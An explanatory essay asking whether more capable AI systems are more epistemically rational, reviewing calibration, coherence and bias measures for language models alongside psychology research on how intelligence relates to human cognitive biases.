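# Does greater capability make AI systems more epistemically rational?

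## What epistemic rationality means and how it is measured

Epistemic rationality means holding beliefs that fit the evidence and revising them in proportion to new evidence. Instrumental rationality means choosing actions that serve one's goals, given what one believes. Someone who correctly puts the chance of rain at 80% and hates getting wet, but leaves the umbrella at home, has made an instrumental error rather than an epistemic one. In *What intelligence tests miss*, the psychologists Stanovich and West (2014) use this distinction to classify known errors of human judgment. They count overconfidence, ignorance of base rates, incoherent probabilities and myside bias (judging evidence in favour of one's prior opinion) as epistemic errors. The instrumental errors they list include overweighting short-term rewards and changing one's preference when the options are reworded.

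Most measured progress in AI has been in capability, meaning how well a system performs tasks with checkable answers, such as solving a maths problem or writing a program that runs. Tests of capability reward right answers, but they usually give no credit for being unsure about a wrong one, and they rarely check whether the system would answer a reworded question consistently. Stanovich and West made much the same criticism of intelligence tests, which don't directly measure rational thinking. In people, intelligence and rational thinking are only loosely correlated. A very capable system could in principle judge evidence poorly, and measurement is needed to find out whether real systems do.

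### Coherence, calibration and response to evidence

Most of that measurement treats a belief as a probability, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Researchers hold such numbers to three standards:

- Coherence: a set of probabilities obeys the laws of probability. The chance of rain and the chance of no rain must sum to 1, for instance, whether or not either number is any good as a forecast.
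- Calibration: stated confidence matches the share of answers that turn out right. Of the things a calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely, about 80% happen.
- Response to evidence: probabilities move when relevant evidence arrives, in the right direction and by the right amount, and otherwise stay put.

A forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still be very inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%.

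A system can be well calibrated without being coherent. Li, He and Li (2026) point out in *Beyond Calibration* that good calibration does not stop a system from rating a claim 70% likely to be supported and, in the same case, 60% likely to be unsupported. Suppose a system assesses ten claims, seven of them true. Asked whether each claim is true, it answers 0.7 every time, which is perfect calibration. Asked whether each claim is false, it answers 0.6 for five claims, three of which are false, and 0 for the other five, all of which are true. These answers are also perfectly calibrated. Yet the two answers about any single claim sum to 1.3 or 0.7 rather than 1, and a bettor who noticed could make a guaranteed profit (the "Dutch book" of Andrews and Sarkar's title).

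### Bayes' theorem and the rare disease

Bayes' theorem fixes how far a belief should move. For a hypothesis $H$ and a piece of evidence $E$,

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

Here $P(H)$ is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and $P(H \mid E)$ is the posterior, its probability afterwards. $P(E \mid H)$ is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

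Stanovich and West illustrate it with a problem that catches out medical staff as well as laypeople. A virus causes a serious disease in 1 person in 1,000. A test detects every real case, but it also comes back positive for 5% of the people who do not have the virus. A randomly chosen person tests positive. How likely is it that this person has the virus? The commonest answer is 95%. The theorem gives

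$$\frac{1 \times 0.001}{1 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.02$$

or about 2%. Counting heads gets there faster: of 1,000 people, one has the virus and tests positive, and about 50 of the 999 others test positive too, so only one positive in 51 is real.

Doing the same calculation in odds shows how far the belief should move. Before the test, the odds of infection are 1 to 999. A positive result is 20 times as likely for an infected person as for a healthy one (100% against 5%), so it should multiply the odds by 20, to 20 to 999. A second positive result, if its errors were independent of the first's, would multiply them by 20 again and bring the probability to about 29%. Someone who answers 95% has given too little weight to the base rate, which is how common the disease was before testing.

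The opposite mistake is to tell everybody "0.1%" whatever their test result. Someone who does this is coherent and, over the whole population, exactly calibrated, since 1 in 1,000 people is infected. But they ignore the evidence entirely, and testing for coherence and calibration would not reveal this.

### Scoring stated confidence

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Answering 0.5 to every yes-or-no question gives a score of 0.25.

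Expected calibration error measures only how closely confidence matches accuracy. To compute it, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, sort answers by stated confidence into ten equal intervals, plus an eleventh bin for answers at exactly 100%. In each bin they take the absolute gap between average confidence and the share of answers that were right, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. They also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. The 11 models in their study stated 88% confidence on average and were right on 79% of questions, an overconfidence of 9 percentage points.

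The measures can disagree. Take three imaginary models that each answer twenty questions and get fifteen right:

| Stated confidence | Overconfidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on ten answers (7 right), 60% on ten (8 right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.225 |
| 75% on all twenty (15 right) | 0 | 0 | 0.188 |
| 100% on ten (10 right), 50% on ten (5 right) | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

Average confidence is 75% in every row, so overconfidence is always zero. But the model that switches between 90% and 60% is overconfident on half its answers and underconfident on the other half. Those errors cancel in the overconfidence figure and show up only in the calibration error. The model that always states 75% is perfectly calibrated but not much help, because its confidence doesn't indicate which answers to check. Stating 100% on some answers and 50% on others adds discrimination, the ability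 to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, and this improves the Brier score.

Greater knowledge alone also improves a model's Brier score, so a larger model may score better than a smaller one without being any better at recognizing its own limits. It therefore helps to look at the separate measures side by side.

### Measuring a bias

Researchers need to know the correct answers to measure calibration, but they can often measure bias without them. They ask the same question twice, change only a feature that should not matter, and take the shift in the answer as the size of the bias. People who see both versions may notice what is being tested, so psychologists often give each version to a different group. Language models are easier to test because an experimenter can put each version to the same model in separate sessions that share no context.

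Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a clean test of this kind by describing the same decision to models in three ways. In the first, the model was told to act if the probability of an event was above one third. In the second, it was told that the penalty for wrongly failing to act was twice the penalty for wrongly acting. In the third, it was offered a bet that gained two points if the event occurred and lost one if it did not. The three descriptions are equivalent for anyone who maximises expected points, because $2p - (1-p)$ is positive exactly when $p$ is above one third. If a model acts on a 40% chance under one description but not under another, the wording has changed its decision. Models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was described as a bet.

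Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether this is irrational, since a risk-averse agent could have reasons to treat a bet differently. Any measure of bias depends on a prior judgment about what should be irrelevant, and that judgment is easier to defend for some features than for others. For example, Andrews and Sarkar found that adding details with no bearing on stock returns to a forecasting prompt could increase the incoherence of the forecasts tenfold, which is hard to justify.

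Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time, and some apparent bias is just noise. To measure the noise, Li and colleagues put every question twice to Jev, a commercial model that outputs a probability instead of text. The sum of its probabilities for a statement and the statement's negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what noise alone would produce.

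### What "more capable" can mean

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but isn't particularly likely to be helpful or to answer as one consistent character. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations, human ratings of its answers, or rewards for answers that a program can check. Reasoning models are post-trained to write out intermediate thinking before the answer. The tokens in that thinking are called thinking tokens, and developers or users can often adjust how many the model produces.

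"More capable" could therefore refer to several things. Researchers mostly rely on four stand-ins:

- Parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Two sizes from one family share most of their training recipe, which makes for a fairly fair comparison, but many developers do not publish the figure.
- Release date. Everyone knows it, and it lumps together size, data, post-training and whatever else changed that year.
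- Thinking tokens. An experimenter can vary these within a single model and change nothing else, though the result says little about differences between models.
- Benchmark scores, which come closest to the definition of capability itself.

A single benchmark is only informative for a while. As Ho, Denain and colleagues explain in an article for the research group Epoch AI, a bad model and a dreadful one both score 0%, a very good model and a superb one both score 100%, and models now pass through the middle quickly. Their remedy, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is to infer one capability number per model from many benchmarks at once:

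$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single capability number for each model reproduces the actual scores on 39 benchmarks very well. This gives some support for treating capability as one quantity, but it leaves open whether that number predicts performance on work unlike the benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that the two models at the top of the index still fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee on Epoch's own real tasks.

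The claim that capability improves calibration means little until someone says how capability is measured, because the choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about rationality. Michael and colleagues asked models to estimate how long a person of a given age and sex would live, and how confident they were that the estimate was within a given number of years. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had a calibration error of 0.185, worse than the 0.142 of the version with 8 billion. On the same questions, the five models that their developers market as reasoning models averaged 0.037, against 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models. Calibration was therefore worse in the model with more parameters but much better in the models built for reasoning. Both comparisons are weak evidence, since the first involves only one pair of models and the reasoning and chat models differ in much besides their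 reasoning.

Another measure of capability is the time horizon, which is expressed in human working time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, fits a curve for how a model's success rate falls as the human time grows, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that length was around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, a leading model of 2025, and METR's original plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), using tasks that take people far longer, and Newsroom America reported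 that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks behind those figures are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can check, and a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do any intellectual work a person does in two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The exact horizons are also less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human timings changed doubling times by less than 10%, but that a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in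 either direction.

The mix of tasks matters most for epistemic rationality. Newsroom America reports that METR also had models score philosophical arguments, and that the models did worse than people. Scoring arguments is much closer to weighing evidence than debugging is.

### What a model states and what it represents

The discussion so far has treated a model's answer as its belief, which is convenient but sometimes wrong. A person can say something false while knowing better, to be polite or because the line is in a script. A language model can produce a false sentence because its internal state is wrong about the world, or because training or the prompt favoured that sentence even though the network carries the right information. The belief is at fault only in the first case, and more knowledge would not fix the second.

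Philosophers distinguish asserting a sentence from reciting it by saying that someone who asserts it vouches for believing it. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models on such sentences. Most of the models recognised the oddity, and most accepted the sentence far more readily when the speaker was only reading its first half aloud from a worksheet. Acceptance rose by an average of 53 points with reasoning switched on and 40 without. So the models can tell asserting from reciting when someone else is talking, but they seem to do it from textbook knowledge of the paradox. Some named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning, and what each model would itself say in a given situation did not match what it inferred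 about another speaker. A model may therefore be able to describe what assertion requires without meeting that requirement in its own output.

Experimenters can also measure the probability a model gives a statement in more than one way. They can ask the model to state a number, or look at the probability it assigns to "yes" as its next token. Li and colleagues did both with the open model Qwen3.8-27B. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to 1. On average, the next-token probabilities summed to 0.74, which shows a bias towards "no", and the stated ones summed to 1.05, which shows a slight bias towards "yes". Andrews and Sarkar accordingly treat coherence as a property of responses, which may or may not correspond to "true" beliefs.

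Smolin and Wilder avoid this problem by defining belief by what it predicts. They gave each model 16 differently worded prompts about each of 500 cases in three fields: kidney disease screening, the deception game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision. They tested whether a single hidden number per case could account for all the answers. For the most capable models, as ranked by a benchmark index, it nearly could, and one plainly stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of the full set of answers. For weak models, the hidden number predicted much less and the stated probability was a poorer guide to it. This supports experiments that simply ask strong models for a probability, at least on questions where nothing pushes the model to misreport. The evidence is about behaviour, whereas other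 researchers look for beliefs in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether a belief needs any particular form there.

They also asked whether a stated belief belongs to the model or only to one line of its reasoning. They had two models reason about each case several times, then drew several probability estimates from each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a given case was due to differences between the lines of reasoning, so two runs of the same model on the same evidence can reach different beliefs.

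## What intelligence does and does not predict about human bias

Psychologists have studied biases in human judgment since the 1970s but still disagree about whether intelligent people are less biased. One side, led by Keith Stanovich and Richard West, holds that intelligence and rationality are separate. The other holds that tests of rationality mostly measure intelligence. Both sides have good data, and much of the disagreement comes from how they measure bias. Whether these findings apply to AI is a separate question.

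In this research, intelligence means whatever makes people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Some researchers measure it with a battery of puzzles, while others use a proxy such as scores on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. They report how strongly intelligence is linked to avoiding a bias as a correlation, $r$, which runs from −1 to 1. At 0, knowing someone's intelligence does not help predict their bias. At 0.3, someone who scores higher than 84% of people on intelligence can expect to avoid the bias better than about 62% of people. Squaring $r$ gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, which is 9% in this example.

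### Biases with no link to ability

Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, reported seven studies in which a long list of biases had no correlation with cognitive ability. The list includes some of the best-known effects in psychology, most of which go back to the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Four of the standard designs are:

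- Framing. Participants choose between two programmes against a disease that will otherwise kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A separate group reads the same options described as deaths: 400 die for certain, or there is a one-third chance that nobody dies. In the original experiment, 72% chose the certain option when they read about lives saved, and 22% when they read about deaths.
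- Anchoring. Participants see an irrelevant number and then estimate a quantity. In the original experiment a rigged wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or at 65, and participants then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.
- Conjunction. Participants read about Linda, who sounds like a feminist activist. One group judges how likely she is to be a bank teller, and another group judges how likely she is to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer description cannot be more probable, but people tend to rate it higher.
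- Base rates. Participants read a sketch of a man drawn at random from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, or from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and judge how likely he is to be an engineer. The two groups of participants give nearly the same answer, although the mix should matter.

In a between-subjects experiment, each participant sees only one of the versions, which keeps the purpose of the experiment hidden. This is also more realistic, since real decisions rarely come with the alternative wording. As Kahneman put it, "much of life resembles a between-subjects experiment".

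The price of this design is that no individual has a bias score. If a student picks the certain option after reading about lives saved, nobody knows what the same student would have picked after reading about deaths. The bias exists only as a gap between two groups. To find out whether intelligence reduces it, researchers have to ask whether the gap is smaller among abler people, and statisticians call this an interaction:

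$$\text{answer} = b_0 + b_1 V + b_2 A + b_3 (V \times A)$$

Here $V$ is 0 for one version and 1 for the other, and $A$ is ability measured from the average. The coefficient $b_1$ is the size of the bias at average ability, and $b_2$ captures any difference in abler people's answers that appears whichever version they read. Only $b_3$, the change in the gap as ability rises, measures whether intelligence predicts bias. Suppose 70% of the less able students choose the certain option in one version and 30% in the other, while 60% and 20% of the abler students do. The abler students are more willing to gamble, but both groups are equally biased because the gap is 40 points in each.

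Stanovich and West found some errors that more intelligent people avoid. One is denominator neglect, such as preferring 9 winning tickets out of 100 to 1 out of 10 because nine is more than one. Another is belief bias, or accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is believable. The same paper offers a framework for predicting where intelligence helps.

### Myside bias

Myside bias is the epistemic error with the best evidence for independence from intelligence. In the 1980s, the psychologist David Perkins asked people to list arguments on a disputed question. More intelligent people gave moderately more arguments overall, but intelligence was much less related to how many they gave against their own position. Maggie Toplak and Stanovich found the same pattern in 2003 with questions such as whether people should be free to sell their organs. Participants gave more arguments for their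 own side than against it, and more intelligent participants were no more balanced.

Paul Klaczynski and his colleagues showed people flawed experiments whose conclusions either supported or contradicted their opinions. Participants with higher verbal ability criticised both kinds better. But participants were harsher on the results they disliked, and the difference in harshness did not correlate with verbal ability.

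One of the 2008 experiments was designed not to rely on participants' existing opinions. American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78.4% of them thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only 51.4% thought Germany should ban it. The statistic was real and described the Explorer. Asked whether the car should be allowed on the streets at all, 73.7% would have kept the German car off American streets, while 39.2% would have kept the Ford off German streets. Students above the median in cognitive ability were as biased as those below it.

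A single null result like this is weak evidence, because interactions are hard to measure precisely. With 100 people in each of four groups (two versions, higher and lower ability), the margin of error on the difference in bias between the higher- and lower-ability groups is about 18 percentage points. If intelligence cut the 27-point bias on the first question by a third, or 9 points, an experiment of that size would usually miss it. The case that intelligence makes no difference therefore depends on how often the null result recurs and on larger samples.

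Stanovich and West (2007) ran the largest early test, with 1,484 university students in two experiments. They compared students whose own circumstances differed, rather than giving them different versions of a story. Smokers and non-smokers rated claims about the dangers of second-hand smoke, heavier and lighter drinkers rated the health risks of alcohol, and more and less religious students rated whether religion makes people honest. Students leaned towards the answer that suited them, and higher-ability students leaned about as far as the others. Across this study and related work, the researchers examined 15 issues that showed this "myside bias", and the bias was not smaller in the higher-ability group on any of them.

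Unlike the car experiment, this design has the weakness that people are not randomly assigned to be smokers or non-smokers. A smoker who has known many healthy smokers has seen different evidence from a non-smoker, so part of the gap between them could come from what they know rather than from bias. If so, we would not expect greater intelligence to close that part.

Ability starts to reduce bias when experimenters tell people outright to set their beliefs aside. In a typical task, participants must assume that all things that are smoked are good for the health and that cigarettes are smoked, and then decide whether it follows that cigarettes are good for the health. It does follow, even though the first premise is false. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* reports an experiment of this type with 76 people, in which the abler half showed less belief bias and ability accounted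 for about 12% of the variation. Participants in the myside studies get no such instruction. They rate an argument about abortion, for example, and have to realise for themselves that their own views on abortion are irrelevant.

### The bias blind spot

Intelligence does not always prevent bias, and it may not help people notice their own biases either. In 2012, West and his colleagues described several biases and asked people how prone they were to each one and how prone others were. Most people said that others were more prone, an effect known as the bias blind spot. People with higher SAT scores or higher scores on measures of reflective thinking tended to have a larger blind spot.

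The 2012 correlation is poor evidence that intelligence harms self-knowledge, though writers often quote it as proof that clever people fool themselves more. A person who claims to be less biased than average may be right. A 2022 retest, covering 18 biases and more than 1,000 people, compared three explanations of the blind spot. The best supported was that people who show it more strongly really are less biased than others. Still, most people claim to be less biased than average, so they can't all be right.

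### Ability, disposition and learned rules

Stanovich built a model of the mind to explain why intelligence helps with some biases and not others. He built it around errors like the one people make on this question: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so how much does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

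The question comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a three-item test that Frederick introduced in 2005 in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*. Another item asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines need 5 minutes to make 5 (5 minutes, though 100 is tempting). The last asks when a patch of lily pads covered half a lake, if it doubles in size every day and covers the whole lake on day 48 (day 47, not day 24). The arithmetic is easy, but many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard answered "10 cents".

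The model builds on dual-process theory, an account of reasoning and decision making that Evans and Stanovich (2013) defend. Type 1 processes are fast and automatic, and need little attention. Type 2 processes are slow and deliberate, and rely on working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. One function of Type 2 processes is to override wrong Type 1 answers.

Stanovich divides the deliberate part of the mind in two. The algorithmic mind sustains a line of thought and suppresses tempting answers. The reflective mind is the set of habits that determines whether someone uses those abilities to check a first answer, look for contrary evidence or wait before deciding. Intelligence tests measure only how powerful the algorithmic mind is, while rationality depends on both minds. *Intelligence and Rationality* (2019) attributes the imperfect correlation between intelligence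 and rationality to this difference.

It also needs learned rules, which Stanovich calls mindware. Intelligence and care won't help someone solve the rare-disease problem if they have never learned that base rates matter. Learned content can also do harm, and Stanovich and West give astrology as an example.

The model predicts that intelligence will matter only when a person knows the relevant rule and notices that it applies. Holding off the tempting answer while working out a better one must also be hard enough to separate strong thinkers from weak ones. Someone who reads only one version of the disease problem gets no hint that their first answer needs overriding, so greater intelligence doesn't help. A warning to ignore prior beliefs provides that hint, and differences in ability then affect how well people do.

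The intermediate results fit this reasonably well. Stanovich and West put the correlation with intelligence at roughly .20 to .35 for tasks of probabilistic and scientific reasoning, such as testing a hypothesis, judging whether two things tend to occur together, or updating on new evidence. These tasks contain traps, but people can recognize them as problems that require some thought.

If disposition matters separately from cognitive ability, measuring it should improve predictions of who falls into the traps. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) reports that it does. Respondents to its questionnaire rate how far they agree with statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness". Their scores correlated with all 20 subtests of the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), a test battery published by Stanovich, West and Toplak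 in 2016. For 17 of the 20, the questionnaire improved predictions beyond what cognitive ability alone could provide.

Myside bias is an exception. Stanovich and Toplak review many studies in which people who scored higher on open-minded thinking were just as biased toward their own side. This is surprising because the questionnaire comes close to measuring willingness to consider the other side, so it should predict myside bias better than anything else does. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* reports a preregistered test in which more open-minded people showed slightly more myside bias, the reverse of the prediction, though the link nearly vanished ($r$ = .05) once the researchers controlled for political affiliation. One possible reason for these results is that the questionnaire covers opinions in general. Stanovich and Toplak point out that people who agree to revise their "opinions"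 in light of evidence may be thinking of which supermarket is best rather than how they vote.

Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues (2018) found that people who scored higher on a standard intelligence test were more likely to give the correct answer straight away, before any deliberation. This weakens the idea that correct answers show self-control, because people who answer this way have no bad intuition to override. They may have practised probability so much that the right answer has become intuitive. The finding is therefore still compatible with an explanation based on mindware, if people have learned it well enough to use it automatically.

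### The case that rationality is mostly intelligence

Critics answer that single bias tasks are crude instruments and that better measurement brings rationality and intelligence closer together. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, gave 331 people in Atlanta ten tests of cognitive ability and four tests of rationality over several two-hour sessions. About half had been to college. The rationality tests were:

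- seven conjunction problems like the one about Linda, with both statements in view;
- problems in which a description suggests one group and the base rate suggests another, such as a stereotypically male description of someone drawn at random from 996 women and 4 men;
- medical problems like the rare-disease one;
- the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to find out whether a rule is false.

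The researchers then estimated latent variables, which capture what several tests have in common. Random error on one test is not shared with the others, so these estimates are in principle free of it. The rationality and general intelligence factors correlated at .54, meaning they share 29% of their variation. That correlation is well above .20 to .35 but far below 1, and a model that forced the two factors to be identical fit the data significantly worse. Burgoyne and colleagues also found that the ability to control attention accounted for part of rationality's link with fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) and all of its link with working memory. This agrees with Stanovich's account of how people resist tempting answers.

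However, their rationality factor is narrower than its name suggests, because it mostly measures resistance to the Linda error. It accounted for 74% of the variation in the conjunction problems, 33% in the stereotype problems and only 11% in the Wason task, where the average participant got fewer than one problem in ten right. None of the tests measured myside bias.

The medical problems had to be left out of the factor because people who did better on everything else gave answers further from the correct one. Error on these problems correlated .32 with scores on a pattern-completion test. In one problem, 1% of the population has skin cancer, and a test detects 99.5% of cases and gives a false positive 0.5% of the time. The correct probability that someone who tests positive has cancer is 67%. A person who sees that the test's accuracy matters but forgets the base rate says 99.5% and is off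 by more than 32 points, while a person who has no idea and says 50% is off by only 17. If something like this explains the result, a little statistical knowledge made the answers worse. Stanovich and West (1998), in *Who uses base rates and P(D/~H)?*, had found a related pattern in more than 900 people. Participants with higher ability were more likely to see that it matters how often the evidence appears when the hypothesis is false, but no more likely to see that base rates matter.

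Other work supports Burgoyne and colleagues' main result. Erceg and colleagues (2022) found only a weak common factor behind performance on bias tasks, which mostly reflected skill with numbers and open-minded thinking. Bates (2025) argued from a twin study that rationality falls under general cognitive ability, but his only measure of rationality was the CRT, whose items are small maths problems. Frederick, who devised the CRT, had found that its scores correlated at about .44 with SAT scores. We can therefore infer little from a CRT result about whether intelligent people judge evidence fairly when they care about the answer.

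Total scores on the CART, Stanovich's own test of rational thinking, correlated at about .70 with cognitive ability. A correlation that high makes it hard to call rationality and cognitive ability separate, as reviewers said when the test appeared.

But a correlation of .70 for the whole battery and correlations of about .30 for individual tasks can both be right. Suppose each of 20 subtests correlates at .30 with intelligence and at .15 with each of the others. The correlation between intelligence and the total is then

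$$\frac{20 \times 0.30}{\sqrt{20 + 20 \times 19 \times 0.15}} = \frac{6}{\sqrt{77}} \approx 0.68$$

Adding up the subtest scores averages out what is specific to each subtest and keeps what they share. Intelligence can therefore be a good guide to how many kinds of error a person avoids overall, but a poor guide to whether they will make a particular one. The critics' number is better for predicting a person's average performance, while Stanovich and West's is better for predicting whether a clever doctor will neglect a base rate.

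### Noise and selected samples

Random error in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero. The article *Overemphasized "g"* makes this a condition for the whole debate: before anyone declares rationality separate from intelligence, the bias measures must have satisfactory reliability. Reliability is the share of the variation in a test's scores that reflects real differences between people and not luck. If both reliabilities are known, the correction is simple:

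$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}}$$

Burgoyne and colleagues report the necessary numbers. Scores on Raven's matrices, the pattern-completion test, correlated at .33 with scores on the stereotype problems. Raven's had a reliability of .81 and the stereotype problems only .46. The correction gives

$$\frac{0.33}{\sqrt{0.81 \times 0.46}} = \frac{0.33}{0.61} \approx 0.54$$

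Correcting for noise raises the shared variation from 11% to 29%. The match with the latent correlation is partly a coincidence, but it shows how much of the gap between the two camps can come from noise. The correlation with intelligence rises from .39 to .52 for the conjunction problems, which have a reliability of .69, but only from .19 to .26 for the Wason task. Noise therefore doesn't explain why intelligence predicts performance on the Wason task poorly.

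Selected samples also lower the correlation. Most of the studies that found no link used university students, who vary less in intelligence than the general population. If students' scores are spread two-thirds as widely as the population's, a correlation of .25 among students corresponds to about .36 in the population. Stanovich and West accept both corrections but reply that the results still leave room for large discrepancies between intelligence and rationality. A sample with unusually many very high and very low scorers raises the correlation instead. Burgoyne and colleagues may have had such a sample, because they mixed students from Georgia Tech, a selective university, with other residents of Atlanta. If so, their correlation of .54 is a little too high.

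Neither correction can change a true correlation of zero, but noise can make a real correlation look like zero. If intelligence and myside bias truly correlated at .30 and the bias score had a reliability of only .10, the observed correlation would be around .09, which a study of 200 people could not distinguish from zero. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, a review of measures for 41 biases and mental shortcuts, found that most of the reported reliabilities were above the usual standard of .70. But only 14 of the studies it reviewed reported any, and it lists myside bias among 11 that researchers had measured only with single-item tasks, whose internal consistency can't be computed. Intelligence may have a small protective effect that studies have been unable to detect. A large effect is unlikely, because many methods have failed to show one, including group comparisons that don't need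 individual scores.

A difference in study design explains more of the dispute than noise does. The conjunction effect was independent of ability when Stanovich and West showed each person one statement, but it correlated at .39 with Raven's matrices when Burgoyne and colleagues showed everybody both. Abler people are more likely to notice that "bank teller" includes "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" when they see the two together, and there is little to notice when they see only one. Stanovich and Toplak recall that almost every bias correlated with intelligence in their group's earliest studies, which seems to conflict with the 2008 paper unless one accounts for the design.

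### When the evidence is political

Intelligence may even make some biases worse, if clever people are better at finding reasons to reject evidence they dislike. In the best-known experiment on this, published as a working paper in 2013, Dan Kahan and his colleagues measured the numeracy (skill with numbers) of 1,111 American adults and then gave them a small table of results to interpret.

In one version, the table described a trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Patients who used the cream were therefore less likely to improve (75%, compared with 84% of the others). Most people said the cream was effective, as the large number 223 makes it appear. More numerate people were more likely to get the right answer.

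Other participants saw the same numbers presented as data on whether crime had fallen or risen in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. In some versions the data linked the ban to less crime, and in others to more. Highly numerate people were now about 45 percentage points more likely to read the data correctly when the right answer suited their politics than when it went against them. For less numerate people the difference was about 25 points. Kahan's explanation was that people accept the tempting first impression when it pleases them and do the arithmetic only when it doesn't, and that only numerate people can benefit from doing it.

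The finding that numeracy widens the gap has not held up well. Persson and colleagues did not confirm it in a preregistered replication in 2021, and Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans in 2023. A similar finding about open-minded thinking is also in doubt. In one study that Stanovich and Toplak review, conservatives and liberals who scored high on open-mindedness disagreed more about climate change than those who scored low, but a later study did not find this. Intelligence seems to have little effect on political bias, and the evidence that it increases the bias is weak.

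Even the original result can be interpreted in more than one way. Someone with good reasons to believe that gun bans reduce crime is entitled to be suspicious of a table that suggests otherwise. Checking surprising evidence more carefully than expected evidence can be rational, but it becomes a bias when the extra care depends on what the person wants to be true.

### Forecasting one's own life

Most of the experiments so far use invented problems designed to invite a wrong answer. Chris Dawson's 2025 study examined a belief that people have practical reasons to get right, their chance of living to a given age. He compared estimates from a survey of English people over 50 with the probabilities in official life tables. People in the lowest 2.5% for intelligence made errors more than twice as large as those of people in the top 2.5%. Dawson also used genetic variants associated with intelligence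 to argue that intelligence contributed to accuracy and was not merely correlated with it through good schooling or health.

This is a large effect by the standards of bias research, but it concerns the size of people's errors rather than their bias. Guesses that are too high as often as they are too low can be far off without being biased in either direction. Intelligence may reduce this kind of scatter without reducing any particular bias. It also helps people know roughly how long others live, which directly improves their estimates. The life table is also an imperfect standard for an individual, because people know things about their own health that no table contains.

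### Which biases intelligence predicts

The strength of the link depends on the bias and on the way researchers measure it.

| Link with intelligence | Errors |
|---|---|
| Strong | Total score on a broad battery such as the CART (about .70); conjunction and stereotype errors when the conflict is in view, after correction for noise (just over .50) |
| Weak to moderate | Single tasks of probabilistic and scientific reasoning (.20 to .35); belief bias, when people have instructions to ignore their beliefs |
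| Little or none | Myside bias; framing, conjunction and base-rate errors, when each person sees one version |
| Disputed | Anchoring; sunk costs |

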